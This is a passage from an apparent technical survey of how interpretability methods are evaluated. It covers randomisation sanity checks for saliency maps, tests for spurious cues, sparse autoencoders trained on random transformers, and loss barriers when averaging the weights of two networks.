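- Large activations usually still dominate after random weights replace trained ones. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 and another of 1, and each gets a fresh random weight. When the first unit's contribution is positive, the second contributes at least as much only about 3% of the time.

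Binder and colleagues seem right to conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. The conflict they report with the blurring test is weaker evidence, because blurred patches also create unnatural images and the results depend on the type of patch, as they acknowledge. Several of them had also helped to develop LRP, one of the methods they defend. Untouched early layers can't explain why Guided Backpropagation gave the same X-ray maps when every weight was random.

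Their objection is strongest for measures that ignore signs. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs. The signed rank correlations that Adebayo and colleagues reported are consistent with this, falling to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Repairing the test

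Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. The first averages the results over noisy copies of each image, which reduces the influence of noise in a single map. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing two maps pixel by pixel. This also means that the order in which layers are randomised no longer matters.

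Entropy is one way to measure complexity. It is low when a few pixels hold most of the score and high when the score is spread evenly. If four pixels hold shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits. If randomisation changes every share to 0.25, the entropy rises to 2 bits. An edge detector would show no rise, and neither would a program that prints noise, because the noise is just as complex before randomisation.

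Hedström and colleagues report that both versions make the test more reliable. But the second assumes that a trained network's map is simpler than a random network's. If a trained network uses evidence from all over the image, its map's complexity may already be too high to rise much further.

### Results from 2026

The test is still in common use, and researchers now also apply its logic to sparse autoencoders. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review, lists it among the measures of fidelity, with versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the similarity measure. After full randomisation, the maps built into its image classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure. But their rank correlation was negative, and the top 10% of the two maps overlapped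 by 0.109, where chance would give 0.10.

Four pixels are enough to reproduce the effect. The maps (1.1, 1.05, 0.95, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.95, 1.05, 1.1) rank the pixels in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99 because all their scores are close to 1. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor way to compare smooth maps without negative scores.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) left out SSIM because Binder and colleagues had criticised it, and used HOG and the rank correlation of absolute scores instead. This only partly addresses their criticism, since they also warned against absolute scores. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used HOG and rank correlation after randomising the last three fully connected layers of a VGG16. For SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, both measures stayed at about 0.99 or higher. That result is hard to interpret because all the convolutional layers kept their trained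 weights.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every weight instead. It computes masks that mark the parts of an image a network needs, and these masks can look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet images, the masks of the trained and random networks had an average correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the masks aren't just edges.

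*GNN-VIEW* (2026) extended the test from image classifiers to a weather model. It compared the trained model's maps with maps from five randomised models, and compared both sets of maps with the input. Comparing them with the input is a useful control for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, because their maps can simply reproduce the input. Both methods did well on a forecast of Hurricane Laura and on 100 other predictions.

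*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used the test to compare models of different sizes, re-initialising ten randomly chosen layers in each. Ten layers are a larger share of a shallow network than of a deep one, so a difference in the scores could come from how much of each network was re-initialised rather than from the maps.

### Why passing is not enough

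*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. A method must respond to changes in the network to explain it, but a method that does so can still be wrong. For example, if we flip a gradient map from left to right, the flipped map changes exactly as much as the original when we randomise the weights. It therefore passes just as well, even though it assigns the scores to the wrong pixels.

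A faithful saliency map has to change when the network's use of the image changes, but not every time a layer is randomised. If randomising a layer hardly affects the network's output, as in the ResNet-34 example, the map should hardly change either.

### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

Researchers can test whether saliency maps are useful in practice by deliberately introducing a flaw and checking whether the maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with spurious cues, which predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. For hand X-rays, they added one cue, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to every training image of a child before puberty. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog breeds.

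They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to images it had placed in other classes switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. In a sound network, this happened less than 10% of the time. Because they knew what each network relied on, they knew that the ideal map for a flawed network would mark only the cue.

The table gives the SSIM between maps of hand X-rays with the tag as the cue. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

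| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network and ideal map, tag present | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Flawed and sound networks, no tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Flawed and sound networks, tag present | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sound network and ideal map, tag present | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the methods can highlight a visible cue if the user already has an image containing it. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the randomisation tests, did best. But the last row shows that the maps also highlighted the tag for a network that didn't rely on it, and Guided Backpropagation again scored highest. This fits the comparison with edge detectors, because a printed tag has sharp edges. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

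The second row represents a user who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the flaw to this user. The high similarity for Guided Backpropagation directly supports that conclusion. The other three methods gave clearly different maps for the two networks, but two sound networks trained from different seeds might also have different maps. Without comparing two such networks, we can't tell whether the difference has anything to do with the tag. A user with only one network could not make either comparison.

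They also tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but the results for other concepts didn't reveal the flaw. With influence functions, more of the top-ranked training images contained the cue when the network was flawed, but the user had to choose a test image that also contained it.

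Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
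|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only group that rejected the flawed network was the one that received a warning and saw TCAV. The explanations may still have had some effect on people who received no warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed network one point below the sound one, while those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. But a rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop a hospital from using a flawed network.

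*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a common score for how well any type of explanation can reveal an unknown cue, and argues that some may be effective. An engineer who already has a list of suspected cues can test each one directly, without a saliency map, as with the triggers that Casper and colleagues planted.

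## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that find directions researchers use to interpret language models, trace behaviour to training data and audit models for hidden aims. Since 2025, researchers have also applied the 2018 randomisation tests to these autoencoders, and several standard scores changed less than expected.

### How the autoencoder finds directions

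Under the superposition hypothesis, several concepts share each unit, but each concept has its own direction and only a few occur at once. A list of activations x is then

x = Σⱼ aⱼ · fⱼ,

where fⱼ is the direction of concept j and most of the strengths aⱼ are zero. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions from the activations alone. It has two parts:

encoder: z = max(0, E · x + b)

decoder: x̂ = D · z + c.

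The numbers in z are called latents, and there are often 16 to 64 times as many of them as there are numbers in x. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction (a column of D) and adds up the results. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower the loss

|x − x̂|² + λ · Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term rewards an accurate copy of x, and the second rewards using few latents. Other designs limit the latents directly. TopK keeps only the k largest for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

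Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third concept, at strength 2, produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). An encoder that takes the dot product of these activations with each direction gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 2, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), the original activations. The first unit is active for both the first and the third concept, but the third latent is active only for the third. This is why researchers expected latents to be easier to interpret than units.

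The example also shows how an autoencoder can miss the third direction. If two latents can be active at once, it can reconstruct every activation perfectly using only (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### Scoring descriptions automatically

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to interpret by hand, so a language model describes them. It receives text on which a latent is active and writes a short description, such as "names of months". A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text.

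*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 scored descriptions by the correlation between predicted and real activations. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that need less compute. In "detection", a language model uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it sees texts with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the latent. A high score means that the description predicts the latent's activity, but not that the network learned the concept during training.

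Researchers had met a similar problem with probes, the simple classifiers that extract a fact from a network's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe reveals what the network represents or has just learned the task itself. As a control, they gave every distinct word a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer was much better at memorising. *Probing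 via Prompting* (2022) objects that random labels don't guarantee that the activations lack the information needed to predict them. For example, activations that identify the word make any fixed labelling of words easier to learn.

### Randomising the language model

Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with three randomised versions. In the first, they redrew every weight at random, matching the mean and variance of the trained weights in its matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings (the list of numbers that stands for each token) and the matrix that turns final activations back into tokens. In the third, they used Pythia's published weights from before training.

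They also needed a control that should score poorly, so they kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers. "Paris", for example, had a different embedding every time it appeared.

For each autoencoder, the researchers scored descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. The randomised models were also closer to the trained one than to the control, in most settings, on measures of how well the autoencoder reproduced the activations, such as explained variance and cosine similarity. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by their description scores.

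Another common measure replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checks how much worse the model's predictions get. This isn't useful for a random model, because it predicts badly with or without the replacement.

One measure did separate the versions. Heap and colleagues used entropy to calculate how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits.

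| Version | Description score, largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Randomised | About as high | Mostly low, without the rise |
| Control | Near chance | High throughout |

Latents from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety and so had higher entropy. Entropy can't replace the description score, because it was also high for the control, whose latents were meaningless. Only the trained models had both high entropy and high description scores.

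### What a random network preserves

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why random transformers produce readable latents. The first is that language is already in superposition when it enters the network, and that random layers preserve this superposition. If the activations are 2 · f₃ and the next layer multiplies them by a random matrix W, the result is 2 · (W · f₃). The direction has changed, but the result still contains one concept at strength 2 for an autoencoder to find. This argument covers only part of what real layers do, because they also replace negative totals with zero.

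The second hypothesis is that random layers make activations sparser, or even create the structure. Heap and colleagues tested this by passing artificial data through a small random network. Autoencoders could describe the network's outputs with few latents almost as well for plain noise as for inputs in superposition. Random layers also made word embeddings easier to describe sparsely. The researchers found some support for both hypotheses and left open which matters more in transformers.

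On either account, the autoencoder may be describing the random network correctly. A random transformer with fixed embeddings still gives "Paris" and "London" different starting vectors. If a latent picks up that difference, "the word Paris" is an accurate description and should score highly, but the score isn't evidence that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

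### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the autoencoder finds the right directions. They first used synthetic data for which they knew the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

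They measured the quality of the copies by explained variance,

1 − (average squared error of x̂) / (variance of x),

which is 1 for perfect copies and 0 for always guessing the mean. They measured recovery by the cosine between each true direction and the closest learned one.

When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four methods reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

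Missing a rare direction reduces accuracy only slightly, because the direction seldom matters. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all occurrences. The three weaker designs therefore captured a larger share of the activity than 7% to 9%. But that doesn't help an auditor looking for a rarely active concept.

For real activations nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary autoencoders with three partly random ones, trained on the same activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B:

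- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while its thresholds and the decoder learn.

They used three tests besides explained variance. For **interpretability**, one copy of GPT-4o-mini described a latent, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts activated it. For **sparse probing**, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession, and measured how accurately it alone could classify new texts. For **causal editing**, they tried to change one fact about a subject by replacing some of its latent activations with those of another subject. For example, if an edit changes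 the model's output for Paris's country to Japan, its output for the city's language should still be French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

In the paper's summary, the baselines nearly match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures don't all come from the same baseline. The full results for BatchTopK look less dramatic:

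| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baseline with fully random directions did well at probing but badly at editing. Its editing score of 0.55 is close to no effect. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails on the target fact and leaves the others alone. The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss, because guessing scores 0.5 and the frozen decoder achieved most of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

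The soft-frozen decoder, which also produced the high interpretability score, is much less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have a negligible chance (below 10⁻³¹⁵) of being able to reach a given concept's direction exactly, but they can easily get partway there. If r is a starting direction and f is a concept's direction at right angles to it, the decoder is allowed to learn 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with f. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the network, so its success is weak evidence that the tests reward random directions. Stricter limits would make it a better control. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to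 0.68.

Across layers, models and designs, trained autoencoders scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with three seeds each, so "match" overstates the overall result. Similar editing scores on the second language model, Llama-3-8B, mean little because even a broken autoencoder that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 there, compared with about 0.53 for trained ones.

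### Whether the metrics or the autoencoders are at fault

Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general. That fits the results on real activations. But on the synthetic data, three of the four designs failed to find directions that the data contained, and better metrics would only have revealed this failure, not fixed it.

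In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each metric five times on the same autoencoder with different seeds, to find how large a difference between two single runs must be before it is unlikely to be noise. The threshold was 0.035 for ordinary sparse probing with one latent, 0.016 for description scores and 0.004 for causal editing. By this standard, the gap of 0.03 in sparse probing between trained and frozen autoencoders is too small for single runs to detect reliably. The thresholds come from a different autoencoder, so they are only a rough guide.

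Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic data with known directions. Autoencoders that had found more accurate directions generally scored higher on sparse probing, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the autoencoder should represent. But the test was too easy. In one version, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

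Another metric, spurious correlation removal, failed outright. Researchers train a biased probe, for instance on data in which all doctors are men, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the latents linked to gender. An artificial autoencoder with perfect directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the metric was set to remove 500 latents, scores also fell as training went on.

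The autoencoders are part of the problem. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that two autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. He also cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes using an autoencoder's latents did worse than plain logistic regression.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a latent stays active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. The tests used TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, which keep only the k highest-ranked latents active. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the probability that a rarely active latent stayed active from 0.645 to 0.497, even though reconstructions became more accurate. Changing the number of latents in the dictionary had little effect. The cut-off at k causes the problem. In one example, a latent ranked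 128th, just inside the limit, fell to 155th after rewording and became inactive.

Huang and colleagues then added a training penalty that keeps a text's active latents above their closest competitors in the reworded version. On new texts, this raised the probability for rare latents by 8.8 points in GPT-2. The probability rose by only 1.7 points in a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 in a Gemma model, so the penalty isn't a general fix. A latent that stays active after rewording also isn't necessarily meaningful, since one that is active on every text would stay active too.

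### What a metric must do to pass

A metric has to fall when researchers randomise what it is supposed to measure, and by more than it varies between repeated runs. What to randomise depends on the claim. Researchers should compare a network with a random one if they claim that it learned a concept, and an autoencoder with one whose directions are random if they claim that it found the right directions. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) made the second comparison on the image model CLIP, using trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Its own scores, which match latents to human-labelled concepts, dropped sharply without training. One existing metric hardly changed on either of two image collections, and another failed on one of them.

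The control also has to rule out the easiest way to get a good score. *SAE-Audit* (2026) scored latents, single units and random directions on passages written to fit their names. These scores didn't separate the three, because units and random directions are active on almost any text. On passages written for a different name, units and random directions still scored 36% to 66%, while the autoencoder's latents scored 2% to 4%. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes could have scored well by using a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the control probes' labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still did better.

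Where the answer is known, as in Chanin's synthetic data, a metric should also give the perfect autoencoder its best score. But it needn't give a random network zero, because a latent for the word "Paris" is real even if training didn't create it. To measure what training added, researchers can subtract the random network's score, just as Hewitt and Liang subtracted the score on random labels. If descriptions score 0.85 on a trained network and 0.80 on a random one, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence of learning.

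## Averaging the weights of two networks

Researchers can compare two trained networks by averaging their corresponding weights and testing the resulting network. This is a form of model combination, the fourth kind of measurement that Steinhardt proposed. It is surprising when the averaged network works as well as the two originals, because each weight in a deep network is useful only in combination with many others.

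Researchers usually test more than the average. They move in a straight line from the weights w₁ of one network to the weights w₂ of the other,

w(α) = (1 − α) · w₁ + α · w₂,

and record the loss at a series of values of α between 0 and 1, without any further training. The key metric in *Model Merging* (2026) and many other papers is the loss barrier, the highest loss on the way minus the average loss at the two ends:

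barrier = max over α of L(w(α)) − ½ · [L(w₁) + L(w₂)].

If the losses along the line are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the barrier is the highest loss minus the mean of the two end losses, or 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero. The formula works best when both ends have the same loss. If the loss rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.3, the formula gives a barrier of 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 even though there is no bump. Some papers avoid this by subtracting a weighted average of the two end losses at each α.

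The test is demanding only if the path is straight. In 2018 two groups found curved paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks. A program finds such a curve by adjusting its shape until the loss along it is low, but a straight line can't be adjusted because its two endpoints determine it.

### Copies of a partly trained network

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used barriers to find out how early in training the outcome is settled. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random changes to the images, such as crops. They then measured the barrier between the copies in error rate instead of loss. They counted anything below 2% as no barrier and averaged over nine combinations of initial weights and training runs.

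| Network | Dataset | Share of training after which copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies separated at the start of training, every network except LeNet had a barrier that reached the error of random guessing, even though both copies had the same initial weights. On CIFAR-10, a few thousand steps of shared training removed the barrier. For the ImageNet networks, the result depended on which images the researchers used to measure the error. On training images, ResNet-50 needed more shared training to remove the barrier than it did on test images, and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at every separation point they tested.

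Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result even if nothing is settled early in training. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, whenever it happened. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

The barrier also predicted whether pruned networks would match the accuracy of full ones. Frankle and colleagues pruned networks by training them, removing the smallest weights, returning the rest to their initial values and training again. With standard settings, the pruned ResNet-20 was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network, and the pruned VGG-16 was 2.8 points less accurate. Pruned networks matched the full ones only when copies of them trained with different data orders were linearly connected. Returning the weights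 to their values from slightly later in training, rather than to their initial values, made the copies linearly connected and brought the pruned networks up to full accuracy.

*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the shared-start experiment with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 and again found that splitting the networks later lowered the loss along the line between their weights. It also measured the curvature of the loss along these lines, because the curvature can change even when the loss stays low.

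### A barrier between two identical networks

The main confound in averaging weights is the order of the hidden units. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the units along with their weights doesn't change the function. The table gives each unit's incoming and outgoing weight.

| Version | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
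| Original | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| After the swap | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every weight in the average is zero, so its output is always 0. At a fraction α of the way from one network to the other, the output is (1 − 2α)² · x, which has already fallen to 0.25x a quarter of the way along. If the inputs are 1 and −1 and the task is to output x, the squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The raw barrier therefore fails the standard of specificity, because it is as high as the error of a network that always outputs 0, even though the two networks are the same function.

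A layer of d units has d! possible orders (1 × 2 × … × d). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that the units of a network with three layers of 512 can be arranged in about 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways without changing the network's output, and those of a ResNet50 in about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Two networks trained from different random weights will almost never have their units in the same order. Frankle and colleagues avoided this mismatch by making copies of one network, so that the units started in the same order.

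### Matching the units first

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained by gradient descent have no barrier between them once their units are in the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways to find that order:

- **Matching activations:** run both networks on the same data and pair the units that respond most alike.
- **Matching weights:** pair the units with the most similar weights, without using any data. Reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the program finds the best order for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds.
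- **Learning the order:** train the arrangement itself to lower the loss of the averaged network. This takes by far the most computation and gives the lowest barriers.

In the two-unit example, weight matching multiplies the weights of paired units and adds up the products. Pairing the units in their existing order gives −4, and pairing them crosswise gives 4. The program uses the crosswise pairing because its total is higher. This pairing makes the two sets of weights identical and removes the barrier.

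Matching also works on the two small networks from the beginning: A, which subtracts one pixel from the other, and B, which counts white pixels. If we average A with a copy of A whose units are swapped, the result always outputs 0 and has a mean squared error of 0.5 over the four black-and-white inputs. Matching the units before averaging removes this barrier. The average of A and B, however, has an error of 0.53 whichever way we pair their units. After matching, the barrier therefore distinguishes A from B, which accuracy on those four inputs could not do, but does not distinguish A from its swapped copy.

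All three methods removed the barrier between separately trained networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues matched two wide ResNets with no barrier left, which they describe as the first such result. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. *BUMP* (2026) adds that the successes on harder data needed a particular kind of normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, though later work removed the normalisation requirement.

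Ainsworth and colleagues also report that matching failed for networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, some networks trained with unsuitable step sizes, and ConvNeXt, whose design allows fewer rearrangements. They constructed weights by hand that no reordering could connect, so the conjecture can hold only for networks that ordinary training finds.

A remaining barrier doesn't prove that no order works, because there are far too many to check and the search may have missed one that does. For example, Ainsworth and colleagues found no linear connection early in training, but Frederik Benzing and colleagues connected networks at initialisation by reusing an order found at the end of training.

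Whether averaging helps can also depend on whether you measure loss or accuracy. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNet20s on parts of CIFAR-100 with opposite mixes of classes, then matched and averaged them. The averaged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy.

### Other symmetries and wider networks

Rescaling a network's weights, like reordering its units, can leave its function unchanged. A unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 100 computes 100 · max(0, x), and so does one with those weights swapped. Averaging the two units makes both weights 50.5 and the output about 25 times too large. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) also lists rotations, where one set of weights rotates the activations and the next rotates them back. It concludes that straight-line connections typically fail for raw weights but often appear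 once researchers account for such symmetries. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in networks without the step that replaces negative totals with zero, reordering can connect solutions that previously had no path of minimal loss between them, even a curved one.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) used this wider set of symmetries to find lines with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers, and between independently trained GPT-2 models. Earlier studies had mostly tried only reordering, so a barrier they found between two transformers may have come from an incomplete search.

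In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that they could connect two networks without reordering neurons by making the networks wider and adjusting the averaged network's confidence. They explain this by showing that each layer's output in the averaged network is a weighted sum of the outputs of the same layers in the two original networks.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose two networks have four hidden units each and both compute x. One uses only units 1 and 2, the other only units 3 and 4, and the unused weights are zero. Averaging halves every weight, so units 1 and 2 now compute

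0.5 · [max(0, 0.5x) − max(0, −0.5x)] = 0.25x.

Units 3 and 4 add another 0.25x, for a total of 0.5x. The averaged network contains both originals, and its output only needs doubling. The factor of a quarter comes from halving two layers of weights, and it shrinks exponentially with more layers. In a classifier, smaller scores can still give the right class, but with too little confidence, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues correct this by dividing the scores by a suitable number, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities.

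*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes other recent work in which the wider two networks were, the more the network made by averaging their weights behaved like an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. Averaging the outputs of two classifiers never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses, even if one recognises cats by their ears and the other by the sofa in the picture. Two very wide networks could therefore have no barrier between them and still work in different ways.

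According to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), earlier results on ResNets show that connections after matching improve with width and worsen with depth.

Most of this work concerns classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) found curved low-loss paths between independently trained generative models, which produce new data, and between contrastive models, which learn to tell matching inputs from non-matching ones. These results extend the 2018 findings to new kinds of network, but they don't show that averaging the networks' weights would work, because the paper notes that a straight line between two networks often has a severe barrier in the middle.

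### Text classifiers with similar test scores

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked whether barriers separate networks that solve a task in different ways. They studied 100 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. For each pair, a network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. Given "The dog scared the cat", a network that only checks for shared words will correctly accept "The cat was scared by the dog", but it will also wrongly accept "The dog was scared by the cat". The diagnostic set HANS contains many pairs that expose this error.

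For every pair of networks, Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on 512 ordinary MNLI examples at steps of 0.1 along the line between them. They summarised these losses by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. If the losses are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, there is no barrier between the two ends, but the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in the middle section, so the gap is 0.2. They then used a clustering algorithm to group networks with small gaps between them. They did the same for 100 networks that judge whether two questions mean the same (QQP) and for 48 that judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

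| Task and test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, standard | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, shared-word traps | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, standard | F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, scrambled word order | F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, standard | Correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from new sources | Correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

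The MNLI result is the most convincing. The clusters came only from the loss on ordinary examples, yet they separated networks whose accuracy on the traps differed by a factor of three. The larger cluster still did badly, since the right answer to every trap is "no" and random guessing would score 50%. It also tended to do worse on another kind of trap, in which the second sentence is a grammatical part of the first. For instance, "If the dog barked, the cat ran" doesn't imply "The dog barked". Juneja and colleagues infer that the larger cluster uses sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the 12 networks in the smaller one treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

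The other two tasks add less evidence. On QQP, the gap between the clusters, relative to the variation within the larger one, was bigger on the standard test than on the scrambled questions. This could mean that one cluster is better at the task overall, and Juneja and colleagues accept that word order may not be the right description of the difference. On CoLA, the smaller "cluster" is a single network.

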